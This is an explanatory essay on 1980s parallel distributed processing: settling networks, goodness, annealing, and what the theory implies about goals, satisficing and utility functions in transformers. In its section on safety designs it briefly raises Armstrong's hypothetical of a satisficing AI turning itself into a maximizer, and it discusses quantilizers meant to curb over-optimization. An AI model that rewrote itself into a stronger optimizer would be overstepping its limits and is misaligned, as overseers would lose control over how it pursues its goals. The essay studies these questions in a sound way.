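# What Classic Connectionist Theory Predicts About Goals and Agency in Neural Networks

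## What the connectionists of the 1980s proposed

Connectionism is an approach to explaining thought, and to building machines that do some of it, with networks of many simple processors that pass numbers to one another. A network's knowledge is stored in the strengths of its connections, and it learns through small changes to them. The approach goes back to the 1940s, lost much of its following after 1969, and returned in the 1980s under the name parallel distributed processing, or PDP. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), written with fourteen colleagues, set it out in two volumes. The networks behind today's chatbots descend from this work, mainly through a training method that the first volume helped popularize. The PDP researchers wrote mostly about perception, memory and language, and little about goals. How far their theory applies to goals matters now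 because people argue about whether AI systems built from such networks have them.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland were cognitive psychologists at the University of California, San Diego. In December 1981 they and Geoffrey Hinton, who had come there as a postdoctoral fellow, decided to write a book on network models. They expected to finish in six months, but it took about four years. The discussion group that formed around the project met twice a week at first, and its members had trained in fields from physics to molecular biology. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, co-wrote a chapter on the cerebral cortex.

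The group opposed the view that the mind works like a program on a serial computer, storing discrete symbols and applying rules to them step by step. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, illustrate that view with the English past tense. A speaker retrieves the sounds of the verb, attaches the past-tense ending and adjusts the ending to fit. This works for any regular verb, including a newly invented one. It fails for "go", so the theory needs a separate memory for exceptions. But "kept" and "said" are exceptions that still have most of the regular ending, and Rogers and McClelland see no principled point at which a verb becomes too irregular for the rule to apply.

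The PDP alternative was a single network that handled both regular and irregular verbs and contained no rules. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that a bouncing ball behaves regularly without applying rules, and they thought much of human behaviour was lawful in the same way. They still saw rules as useful approximations, like Newton's mechanics, which works well over a wide range but breaks down in some cases that need a finer theory.

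They also argued from speed. Neurons work in milliseconds, about a million times slower than the computer components of the day, yet people recognize a word or recall a fact in about a second. That leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain must do many things at once. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton give an everyday example in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*. McClelland reached from his keyboard for a small knob on a desk that also held a coffee mug, and found that he had grasped the knob with his hand upside down. The posture was awkward, but it suited the mug, the terminal, the knob and the joints of his arm all at once. Much of PDP theory concerns soft constraints of this general kind. A soft constraint is a weighted preference that two features should occur together or apart, and stronger preferences can override it.

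### Units, weights and learning

A unit is a simple processor that holds one number, its activation. Other units send it their outputs along connections, and each connection has a strength, its weight. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it. The unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection and adds up the products. This sum is the net input, which Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, write as

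netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the activation of sending unit j and wᵢⱼ is the weight from j to i. An activation rule then converts the net input into the unit's new activation. It may be a threshold, so that the unit is either on or off, or a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

Suppose a unit has three senders with activations of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the connection weights are 2, −1 and 3. The net input is (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) + (3 × 0) = 1.5. If the unit has a threshold of 1, it switches on. If it uses the usual sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−net), its activation becomes about 0.82. The third connection has the largest weight but contributes nothing, because its sender's activation is 0.

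Nearly all the learning rules in PDP descend from a proposal that the psychologist Donald Hebb made in 1949: when two connected units are active together, strengthen the connection. The delta rule adds a teacher, who supplies the activation that the unit ought to have had. Each weight then changes by

learning rate × (target − activation) × sender's activation.

Suppose the target in the example is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The unit's activation was 0.18 too low, so the first weight rises from 2 to about 2.09 and the second from −1 to about −0.95. The third weight doesn't change, because its sending unit was inactive and didn't contribute to the error. Given the same input again, the unit now has an activation of 0.83. These networks learn through a very long series of adjustments of about this size.

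Connectionists held that "all the knowledge is in the connections", so these networks have no separate list of facts for another part of the system to consult. They also held that the networks have no executive, since every unit does its own small job and none controls the rest.

### Patterns that stand for things

The PDP group preferred distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. The simplest alternative is to set aside one unit for each thing, such as a unit for chimpanzees. In a distributed representation, similar things have similar patterns, so what a network learns about chimpanzees tends to generalize to gorillas without anyone programming it to.

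Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart explain generalization in the first volume with an example about apes and onions. A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights on connections from the units active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, that prediction weakens, provided the patterns for all the apes have some units in common. When the facts are unrelated, the same overlap has harmful effects, which the researchers call interference.

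### Networks that settle and networks in layers

The PDP volumes contain two rather different families of network, and results about one do not automatically hold for the other.

In a settling network, connected units influence each other in both directions, typically with the same weight each way. An input fixes or biases some of the units, and the rest keep updating until the activity stops changing. This stable state is the network's answer. The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that, with symmetric weights and units that update one at a time, each update improves or preserves a single overall score, called goodness in the PDP volumes. The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski describe in the first volume, is a settling network that learns. It alternates between a phase in which examples fix the states of some units and a phase in which all units update freely. Learning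 raises the weights between units that are on together in the first phase and lowers the weights between units that are on together in the second, until the network's free-running behaviour resembles the examples.

In a layered network, activity passes once from input units to output units, usually through hidden units that have no direct contact with the outside. The exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on, shows why hidden units matter. A threshold network without them cannot solve it. Each input alone has to push the output over its threshold, so both together push it further over, when it should be off. Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, describes a solution that uses one hidden unit. Its threshold is 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2, which exactly cancels the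 two inputs.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had analysed such limits in 1969, and they doubted that anyone would find a good way to train networks with hidden units. A teacher can supply targets for the output units, but nobody knows what the hidden units should do. Backpropagation, which several people discovered independently, solves this by calculating an error for each hidden unit from the errors at the output. The procedure compares the network's output with the target to get an error for each output unit, then sends these errors back along the same connections. A hidden unit's error is the sum of the errors of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and scaled by how responsive the hidden unit was at that moment. If there are more layers, the procedure repeats this calculation for each one, back to the input. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction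 that reduces the output error.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams ran exclusive-or hundreds of times this way. One run took 558 passes through the four cases to reach a solution that was roughly a mirror image of the design they had worked out by hand. The network got stuck in only two runs. This mattered because backpropagation is not guaranteed to find the best weights, and Minsky and Papert's worry could have proved right in practice.

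### What a transformer shares with them

A transformer, the network design behind present-day language models, belongs mainly to the layered family. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, a distributed representation now called an "embedding". It passes these lists through a stack of layers, and backpropagation sets the weights. In the usual first stage of training, the network predicts the next word in a text, and the error is used to correct the weights. This task came soon after the PDP volumes. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman, a member of the group, published a small network that learned to predict the next word in simple sentences. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the network's hidden units came to separate nouns from verbs, although nobody had labeled the words as either.

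Elman lacked scale. Rumelhart considered backpropagation impractical for problems that needed more than a few hundred thousand connections. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. Faster computers and more data account for much of the difference, but deep networks were also hard to train. The error signal shrinks at each layer on its way back because backpropagation keeps multiplying it by numbers below one. Thomas and McClelland list two remedies, among others: new kinds of unit and a rise in computing power of perhaps a million times since the early 1990s.

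Attention is the main new feature of the transformer's design. To interpret "bat" in a sentence about hitting a ball, the network forms a query from that word and compares it with the representation of every other word in view. The comparisons produce positive weights that sum to one, which the network uses to blend the other words' representations into the one for "bat". In effect, it computes some of its connection strengths anew for each sentence. The 1986 volumes contain something loosely similar, units that multiply two signals so that the activity of one unit sets the effective weight between two others. Rumelhart and McClelland describe a scheme of Hinton's that uses such units to recognize rotated letters, and they suggest that a fuller version could focus a network's attention on one pattern after another. That scheme handles a single pattern at a time, whereas a transformer draws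 on many words at once.

It is less clear how much transformers share with the settling family. McClelland and colleagues say that BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, "employs mutual constraint satisfaction", since at each stage every word's representation helps to shape all the others. That fairly describes how the words interact, but BERT runs through a fixed number of stages and stops, whether or not it has reached a stable state. Its weights are also not symmetric, so Hopfield's result does not cover it. The resemblance is looser in models that write from left to right, including the familiar chatbots, because earlier words constrain the reading of later ones but not the reverse.

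The last difference matters most for goals. After next-word training, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers or carries out tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the weights change to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score provides less information than a target because it does not specify the correct output. Rumelhart and McClelland remark that learning from such indirect feedback was difficult but central to better models, and point to work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton. Most of the networks in the two volumes learned without such feedback.

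### Three present disputes

The first dispute is about utility functions. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers options with a higher average number, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. No utility function fits someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Preference consistency is the degree to which choices obey the conditions that rule out such cases. Some writers on AI expect training to make capable networks more consistent, until they pursue a single ranking of outcomes in every situation. Others expect a trained network to remain a collection of tendencies that different situations bring out. Goodness measures how well a network's own state fits its constraints. It resembles a utility function because the network pushes it upwards, but showing that the network has preferences about the world takes further argument.

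A capability jump is a large rise in measured ability over a small increase in training, size or time. If jumps are common, testing today's model reveals little about a slightly larger one. Symbolic theories could readily explain jumps. In those Rogers and McClelland describe, a child lacks a rule until an "aha moment" and has it afterwards. PDP networks learn by small weight changes, which suggests gradual improvement but doesn't guarantee it. In the worked example above, a unit with a threshold of 1 is off at a net input of 0.99 and fully on at 1.01.

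The remaining dispute concerns value representations, the internal states of a network that represent what it favours or avoids and that affect its behaviour. The second condition matters because a researcher may be able to read a preference off a network's activity and still find that altering the activity doesn't change what the network does. People disagree about whether such states sit in a few identifiable places or spread across the whole network and shift with context. McClelland and colleagues mention something similar, models in which units stand for goals, such as typing a particular letter, with connections from goals to subgoals, then to actions and muscle movements. Modellers put those goals in by hand, so they are weak evidence about where a network would keep goals that it had learned.

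### What the framework can predict

In 2023 someone asked on an internet forum why people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend, so rarely read the PDP volumes. One person answered that PDP is an early name for deep learning, so a modern course already teaches whatever was useful in it. Another commenter, who admitted knowing almost nothing about the work, was harsher. They expected a "theory" that recommends joining many simple units together but answers no interesting question, such as how to detect that a network has begun to carry out general-purpose search. They also asked whether PDP had made any universal quantitative prediction about neural systems, such as forecasting how performance would grow with network size twenty years before anyone built the networks.

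The sceptic is right about the general framework. Rumelhart and McClelland had already acknowledged that their PDP notation can describe virtually any computing device, serial or parallel, so the framework itself rules out almost nothing. Smolensky, in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, also thought it too early for definitive assessments of the approach.

Particular models are different because they add assumptions that can turn out false. A threshold network without hidden units provably cannot compute exclusive-or. The group also had a small curve relating performance to network size. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, varied the number of hidden units, H, in networks learning exclusive-or, and found that they needed about 280 − 33 log₂ H presentations. The formula gives 247 for two hidden units and 115 for thirty-two, close to the measured averages of 245 and 120. But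 Chauvin fitted it after the fact to one toy problem, and it held only up to about forty hidden units. Nobody derived it from the theory, so it does not meet the sceptic's demand.

For goals, then, "predict" can only mean working out what a given type of network would do if its assumptions also held for the systems people now build. The PDP authors themselves wrote that units can stand for goals. It follows from distributed representation that a network will carry a lesson over to similar cases. This should apply to a lesson about what to avoid as much as to one about apes and onions, although the authors did not draw that conclusion. The claim that a trained network has no single utility function is a later reading of their work, and it needs evidence from later networks.

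## How a network settles on an answer, and in what sense it satisfices

Goodness is the closest thing in the PDP volumes to a quantity that a network maximizes. A settling network often stops below the highest goodness it could reach. Whether this makes it a satisficer, a system that accepts an option once it meets a set standard, depends on why it stops.

### How goodness rises

Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, treat each unit as a hypothesis, such as that a room contains an oven. A connection is then a soft constraint between two hypotheses, and an input from outside is evidence for or against one of them. The goodness of a whole pattern of activity, G, combines the two:

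G = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ + Σ inputᵢ aᵢ

The first sum takes each connected pair of units once and multiplies their two activations by the weight between them. The second multiplies each unit's activation by its input.

An example network has three units, each either on (1) or off (0). The weight between units 1 and 2 is +2, between units 1 and 3 it is −3, and between units 2 and 3 it is −1. The inputs to units 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0 and 1. The table gives the goodness of all eight states with these inputs, and with the input to unit 3 changed to 3.

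| Units that are on | G, input 3 = 1 | G, input 3 = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 |
| all | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose all the units are off at first and update one at a time. A unit comes on if its net input, which now includes the input from outside, is above zero, and otherwise goes off. If unit 3 updates first, its net input is 1 and it comes on. Unit 1 then has a net input of 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 and unit 2 has −1, so both stay off and the network has settled with G = 1. If unit 1 updates first, its net input is 0.5 and it comes on. Unit 2 then receives 2 from unit 1 and comes on as well. Unit 3 now has a net input of 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, so it stays off and the network has settled with G = 2.5. The order of updating is random in these models, so the same network can settle on the best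 answer or on a much poorer one.

G rises even though no unit calculates it, because switching a unit on changes G by exactly that unit's net input. A unit that comes on only when its net input is positive, and goes off only when it isn't, can never lower G. This is the core of the result in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982). Hopfield used the negative of G and called it energy, so raising G in a PDP network corresponds to lowering energy in his. On-off units have only a finite number of states, so the network must end in a state where no change to a single unit would raise G.

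Both of Hopfield's conditions matter. If all three units update at once, units 1 and 3 come on together and goodness falls from 0 to −1.5. If the weights are not symmetric, a network may never settle. For example, if unit A copies unit B and B does the opposite of A, the pair cycles forever. Symmetric weights can still express a one-way constraint. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) takes the constraint "if A then B", with a penalty of 2 for breaking it. A network can express this if goodness falls by 2 whenever A is on and rises by 2 whenever both are on, which needs only a bias on A and a symmetric weight between A and B. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the approach to units with values between on and off.

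Inputs change which state is best. With an input of 3 to unit 3, the best state is the one with only that unit on. But a network that has already settled with units 1 and 2 on will stay there, because unit 3's net input is still 3 − 4 = −1. The network will leave that state only if the input exceeds 4. Two networks with the same weights and inputs can therefore settle in different states because of what happened earlier.

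Rumelhart and colleagues show a similar effect with 16 units that stand for the corners of a Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as facing left or right. Their simulations ended in only three of the 65,536 possible on-off states. Two were the normal ways of seeing the cube. The third, an impossible cube with two front faces, appeared occasionally when the input was strong. It has lower goodness than the other two, but changing any one unit would not improve it.

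### The room network

Their larger example concerns knowledge of rooms. The researchers asked two people to imagine an office, a living room, a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, and to judge which of 40 descriptors, such as "ceiling", "very small" and "toaster", applied to each. Repeating this gave sixteen descriptions of each type of room, 80 in all. This was a quick way to get data for an illustration, not a formal experiment, and the researchers adjusted the data slightly to bring out certain points.

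The network has one unit for each descriptor, and it did not learn. A formula set each weight from how often two descriptors went together:

wᵢⱼ = ln [P(both) × P(neither) / (P(only i) × P(only j))]

Suppose 30 out of 100 rooms have both an oven and a refrigerator, 50 have neither, 10 have only the oven and 10 have only the refrigerator. The weight is then the logarithm of (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 15, or about 2.7. Two descriptors that occur independently have a weight of zero between them. Each unit also has a constant input, which is positive if its descriptor usually applies and negative if it usually doesn't.

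The researchers held the units for "ceiling" and one other descriptor on and let the remaining units settle. Forty on-off units have about a trillion possible states, yet from these starts the network reached only five, one for each type of room. With "oven" held on, the units for a sink and a refrigerator came on, then the one for "small", and the network ended in a standard kitchen with a toaster, a coffeepot and a telephone, although no unit stands for kitchens. In this network a schema, the organized knowledge of a type of situation, is a stable pattern that the weights produce when suitable input arrives, whereas earlier theorists had pictured it as a structure stored in memory.

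When "bed" and "sofa" were both fixed on, the network settled on what Rumelhart and colleagues describe as "a large, fancy bedroom", with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, rather than on any of the five standard rooms. The standard bedroom is medium-sized, but the sofa made a large room more likely, which in turn changed what else the room was likely to contain.

Some mixtures have much lower goodness. The standard office has neither a window nor drapes. Adding both lowers goodness only slightly, but adding just one lowers it clearly more. Between the standard bedroom, kitchen and bathroom, goodness drops below zero, so a mixture of all three satisfies the constraints less well than the state with every unit off.

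### Harmony and temperature

A network that only climbs cannot leave a low peak. Ackley and colleagues deal with this by making the updates random. In their Boltzmann machine, a unit comes on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−net/T))

where T is the computational temperature. Take the three-unit network when it has settled with only unit 3 on. That unit's net input is 1, so at T = 1 an update switches it off 27 per cent of the time, and from there the network can reach the better state. At T = 0.25 an update switches it off only about 2 per cent of the time.

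Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, uses the same kind of noise in a network with two layers. Units in the lower layer represent features of a situation and take the value +1 or −1. Each unit in the upper layer, which he calls a knowledge atom, stands for a small group of feature values that tend to occur together. Harmony, H, is his version of goodness. An inactive atom adds nothing to it, and an active one adds

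strength × [(matches − mismatches) / number of features − κ]

where κ sets how close the match has to be. Suppose an atom covers four features and three of them match. The fraction is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. If κ is 0.25, activating the atom raises harmony, and if κ is 0.75, activating it lowers harmony.

If either kind of network runs for long enough at a fixed temperature, the probability of finding it in a given state is proportional to e^(H/T), or e^(G/T) for the Boltzmann machine. Smolensky explains why the relationship should be exponential. If a network has two unconnected parts, its harmony is the sum of their harmonies. The parts don't influence each other, so their probabilities should multiply. Exponentials are the only continuous functions that turn addition into multiplication.

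The relative probability of two states depends only on the difference in their goodness divided by the temperature. The two stable states of the three-unit network differ in goodness by 1.5, so at T = 1 the better one is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as the other. At T = 0.5 it is e^3, or about 20, times as likely. When all eight states are included, the network spends 60 per cent of its time in the best one at T = 1 and 92 per cent at T = 0.5. Doubling all the weights and inputs would have the same effect as halving the temperature, so a value of T is meaningful only relative to their scale.

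Low temperatures favour the best state but make it slow to reach, because the network seldom leaves the state it is in. The usual solution is to start hot and cool gradually, which is called simulated annealing after a process in metalworking. At high temperatures, small differences in goodness have little effect, so the network moves freely and spends most of its time in broadly good regions. As it cools, finer differences matter more. Smolensky also mentions that noise may be unnecessary with graded units. In the simulations of such units that he worked on with Rumelhart and colleagues, activity moved smoothly between states and typically missed the poor peaks where networks of on-off units get stuck.

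Smolensky tested annealing on a simple electrical circuit with two resistors in series. The network had to work out how the current and voltages change when one resistance rises and the battery and the other resistor stay the same. It had 14 feature units and 65 knowledge atoms, each standing for a combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow. He could prove that the correct answer had the highest harmony of any state. The network reached that state in 28 of 30 runs as the temperature fell from 4 to 0.25, and the main parts of the answer became fixed over a fairly narrow range of temperatures. The network also responds to questions that have no correct answer because the given facts contradict each other. In that case, the states of highest harmony are those that break as few circuit laws as possible.

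### Three senses of "good enough"

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, set out the idea of satisficing in two papers in the mid-1950s. One of his examples is a person selling a house, who decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called such a standard an aspiration level. It can rise when good offers come easily and fall when they don't, but the seller can always apply it without knowing the best possible offer.

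A settling network keeps changing as long as a single change improves G, and it stops when none does, even if the state it has reached is poor. It has no aspiration level. If the three-unit network had one set at G = 0.5, it would have stopped as soon as unit 1 came on first, and unit 2 would never have come on. If the level were 2, the network could not have come to rest at G = 1, as it did when unit 3 came on first.

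Rumelhart and colleagues write that a network settles into a "locally optimal state", and they add in a footnote that noise and annealing can, under some conditions, ensure that it finds the best state overall. A local optimum can be the desired result. In Hopfield's memory network, each stored item is a stable state, and an input that resembles one item should lead to that item even if another has lower energy.

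Compromising among constraints is also different from satisficing. The best state of the three-unit network leaves unit 3 off, even though that unit has a positive input. G would be 3.5 if every positive term could count at once, but the negative weights limit it to 2.5. Ackley and colleagues describe this kind of situation when they contrast strong constraints, which any solution must meet, with weak ones, which only add a penalty when broken. They note that even the best interpretation of an image often breaks some constraints. A shopper who weighs price against quality and buys whatever is best on balance is also compromising, but is still maximizing. So the fancy bedroom is not evidence that the room network satisfices.

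Rumelhart and colleagues and Smolensky use the words "maxima" and "optimal" to describe settling, and neither source calls it satisficing. In Smolensky (1988), the room network is "greedily maximizing harmony". His later work on language also relies on optimization. Smolensky's *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages* treats a grammar as a set of soft constraints that define an optimization problem, with the well-formed expressions as its solutions. Prince and Smolensky, in *Optimality*, call optimization a principle of neural computation. The claim that PDP networks satisfice is a later reading, which the term "constraint satisfaction" may encourage. The claim is wrong about settling if "satisfice" has Simon's meaning.

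Two passages come closer to Simon's idea of satisficing. Rumelhart and colleagues built a network that plays noughts and crosses and makes its move when the activation of one response passes a preset threshold. The threshold applies to the response's activation, not to how well the game is likely to go. In the other passage, from 1988, Smolensky describes a cognitive system as one that keeps a large number of goal conditions met, at an "adequately constant level", over a wide variety of environments. He mentions the cockroach, which keeps its food, its oxygen and even its risk of a fatal footstep within narrow limits. In one paper, Simon imagines a similar organism, with several needs to keep at a sufficient level and no overall quantity to maximize. But in Smolensky's sense of "goal", a system need not represent its goals, and he does not say that harmony measures how well it meets them.

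### If the network had unlimited time

Smolensky proved that if annealing lowers the temperature to zero slowly enough, the probability that the network ends in the best state approaches 1. This is a difficulty for the view that settling inherently falls short of the best answer, because it suggests that the network is a full optimizer that usually has too little time to reach that state.

The theorem requires extremely slow cooling. Stuart and Donald Geman showed in 1984 that lowering the temperature in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates is slow enough. On that schedule, the temperature reached after a thousand updates is halved after a million updates and halved again after a trillion. Practical schedules are much faster and don't guarantee that the network will reach the best state. Ackley and colleagues expected annealing to "clearly fail" when the best state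 is deep, narrow and isolated, because the early search over broad regions gives no information about where it is.

Real settling networks do miss the best answer, because they have too little time or an unlucky start. Smolensky notes that the chance of ending at the wrong peak increases as the search time gets shorter. With more updates and slower cooling, the shortfall tends to shrink, whereas a house seller who has accepted a good enough offer does not resume the search when given more time. This matters if someone hopes that AI systems built on these principles would stop at moderate results, because a limit that comes from weak search will loosen as computers get faster.

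### What goodness ranks

A network that always found the state with the highest goodness still might not be pursuing anything in the world, because G ranks only the network's own states. In the room network, the weights come from frequencies, so high goodness roughly means that a combination of features is likely.

Smolensky derives harmony from the same kind of reasoning. He starts with a system that has recorded how often certain patterns occur, and finds the probabilities that fit those frequencies while assuming as little else as possible. Suppose there are two features, and the system's only data is that the first is present 80 per cent of the time. It should then assign 40 per cent to each of the two situations in which the first feature is present, and 10 per cent to each of the other two, because it has no information about the second feature. The states with the highest harmony are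 the ones to which such a system should assign the highest probability. A network with smoke as its input might settle on "the house is on fire" because that interpretation fits the smoke best, so its answer is not evidence that it favours fires.

Goodness is closer to preference when some of the units stand for actions. In the noughts-and-crosses network, a line that already holds two of the player's own pieces strongly excites the response that would complete it, so settling toward higher goodness selects winning moves. The hand-set weights thus encode something like a preference for winning. But settling still maximizes the fit between a move and the weights for the current board. Showing that the network has a utility function would require showing that its choices are consistent across situations, which Hopfield's result doesn't establish.

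### Attention as one step of settling

Most of the networks people now worry about are transformers, which don't settle, so it is fair to ask why any of this should apply to them.

Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, found a closer connection than the two designs suggest. They studied a newer kind of Hopfield network, whose state is a list of continuous numbers, q, and which stores a set of patterns of the same form. To retrieve a pattern, the network first compares q with each stored pattern by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the products, which gives a similarity sᵢ. It then converts the similarities into positive weights that sum to one:

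pᵢ = e^(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βsⱼ)

Finally, it averages the stored patterns using these weights and replaces q with the result. Every such update lowers an energy function or leaves it unchanged, as in Hopfield's original network.

Attention performs this calculation. The query from the current word takes the place of q, and the representations of the words in view take the place of the stored patterns. The constant β acts as an inverse temperature. If two patterns have similarities of 2 and 1 to the query, the first receives 73 per cent of the weight when β is 1 and 98 per cent when β is 4. When the stored patterns are well separated, a single step lands very close to the best match. When several are alike, the step produces a blend of them. Each layer of BERT runs several separate attention calculations, called heads, side by side. Ramsauer and colleagues found that the heads in the early layers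 mostly average over many words.

The equivalence covers only one step of one component, attention. A Hopfield network would repeat the step until nothing changed. A transformer takes it once, sends the result through other calculations, and then takes the next step in a new layer with different weights. Nobody has found a single energy function that falls from the first layer of an ordinary trained transformer to the last. The patterns in Hopfield's network are also memories held in the weights, while a transformer computes its patterns afresh from each text. The mathematics that attention shares with settling therefore does not make a chatbot a system that climbs towards maximum goodness.

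Some later models do settle. Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, redesigned the transformer's layer so that applying it repeatedly lowers one overall energy, and used it to fill in missing parts of images and find anomalies in graphs. Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained a model to score how well a candidate prediction fits its context. The model then improves the candidate in small steps, and it can take more steps when the problem is hard. These designs are much closer to the PDP picture than standard transformers are, but the familiar chatbots don't use them.

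Running a network until it settles doesn't always give a better answer, either. In *In-Context Denoising with One-Layer Transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) trained a single attention layer to clean up noisy data using other examples in its input. The layer learned to take one step down an energy function. That step gave better answers than continuing to a stable state, which would have returned a copy of one of the examples or a false blend. Stopping early worked because the state with the lowest energy was not the best answer to the task. The result resembles satisficing, but again the layer uses no aspiration level.

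### Designs that limit optimization on purpose

Some AI safety researchers want systems designed to stop short of full optimization. They usually worry that the scores given to a system will contain mistakes, and that a strong enough search will find the actions whose scores are most wrong.

Jessica Taylor proposed one such design in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same position. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, q, of the distribution. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and one of them is a disaster that scores highest by mistake. A maximizer always chooses the disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 actions, so it chooses the disaster one time in a hundred. Picking at random from all 1,000 would choose it one time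 in a thousand. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what the base behaviour would cause.

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so if ordinary behaviour already carries a serious risk, multiplying that risk by ten may be unacceptable. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a brilliant action that is very rare in the base distribution.

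Like the quantilizer, a network at a fixed temperature chooses at random with a bias towards high scores, but it has no ceiling on how much more likely an action can become. Suppose the disastrous action scores 20, the 999 others score between 0 and 1, and the probability of each action is proportional to e^(score/T). At T = 1 the disaster is almost certain. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so a hugely inflated score does no more damage than one inflated just enough to rank first. A common way of using language models has a similar ceiling. The model writes n answers and a separate program picks the one with the highest score, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one.

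Simon's rule would not provide this protection, because an aspiration level limits how much the system requires but puts few limits on how the system gets it. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that an AI that only has to reach a set level of expected utility might do so by turning itself into a maximizer, since that would meet the standard and the rule doesn't forbid it.

A network's situation is the main restriction on where it can settle. In the room network, fixing "bed" on creates a dip in goodness between the starting state and the kitchen, so a network that can only increase goodness settles on the bedroom. If "oven" is fixed on instead, the dip is between the starting state and the bedroom.

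## Goals as activity patterns formed by context

In the room network, the weights, the units that the researchers keep switched on, and some randomness determine where the activity settles. People are less predictable from their surroundings. Someone who walks into a kitchen may start cooking or look for lost keys. Rumelhart and colleagues turn to this problem late in their chapter, where they admit that they have so far left out goals.

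### Two paragraphs from 1986

Their answer takes up two short paragraphs under the heading "Goal Direction in Thinking". They write that goals can be patterns of activation that can serve as one source of input to thinking, alongside the senses and earlier thoughts. Goals also organize sequences of thought, with smaller goals serving larger ones. The researchers can easily imagine a network that learns to produce the pattern for a suitable subgoal when given a larger goal and a description of the situation.

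They give no example, but the three-unit network shows how a goal could act as an input. The activity pattern for a goal, held elsewhere in the system, might raise the input to unit 3 from 1 to 3 and so change which state is best. A network that had already settled in the old best state would stay there, so a new goal might change what the network does next time without interrupting what it is doing now.

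Rumelhart and colleagues leave out most of what a theory of goals needs. They don't explain where the largest goals come from, what keeps a goal's pattern active while the surroundings change, or how a network would learn its subgoals. Backpropagation might produce goal patterns in the hidden units of a network trained on correct actions, but they don't try this in the chapter. They call their ideas about thinking "highly speculative and detached from any particular PDP model".

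The noughts-and-crosses network doesn't test the idea either. It has 67 units: nine for the possible moves, 18 for the pieces on the board and 40 that detect patterns along a line, such as two enemy pieces. None represents the goal of winning, which is only implicit in the hand-set weights. These give the highest priority to completing a line, then to blocking the opponent, and much less to extending a single piece. Given the same board, the network always has the same tendencies, and no input would make it play to lose.

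A goal in a PDP network could be a temporary pattern of activity or a lasting set of priorities in the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the first kind but don't build it. They do build priorities into the weights, though they don't describe these as a goal. A pattern of activity can disappear when the context changes, while priorities in the weights remain even when nothing in the situation brings them out.

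### Asking a waitress for aspirin

Smolensky uses an example from the AI researcher Roger Schank. A diner in an expensive restaurant gets a headache and asks the waitress for an aspirin. The diner has never had a headache in a restaurant before. The usual plan for a headache is to go to the medicine cabinet at home, and the usual plan in a restaurant is for getting a meal. The new plan draws on both, and on the knowledge that good restaurants try hard to please their customers and that the waitress is the person to ask.

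Smolensky proposes that memory holds only knowledge atoms, the small groups of feature values in his harmony network, and that a situation activates whichever atoms fit it and each other. A schema is then a group of atoms that happen to be active together. This would explain a request that draws on knowledge of both restaurants and headaches, which a finished script for either one would not contain.

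His evidence comes from McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading. People perceive letters more easily in a made-up word such as MAVE than in a jumble. The model has no unit for MAVE, but the letters partly activate the units for MAKE, WAVE and HAVE, which together support the letters they share with MAVE. A jumble weakly activates many words that have little in common, so they give its letters hardly any support. Assembling a schema on the spot therefore works only if the active pieces are consistent with one another.

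Smolensky's diagram of the restaurant example has arrows leading from each script to "inferences, goals". If the situation assembles the script, and the script supplies the goals, then the situation also helps to assemble the goals, though Smolensky doesn't draw this conclusion himself. We can also infer from his model that a network could form a new goal by combining pieces of familiar ones. In a situation unlike anything in its experience, it might form no clear goal at all, as happens with the jumbled letters.

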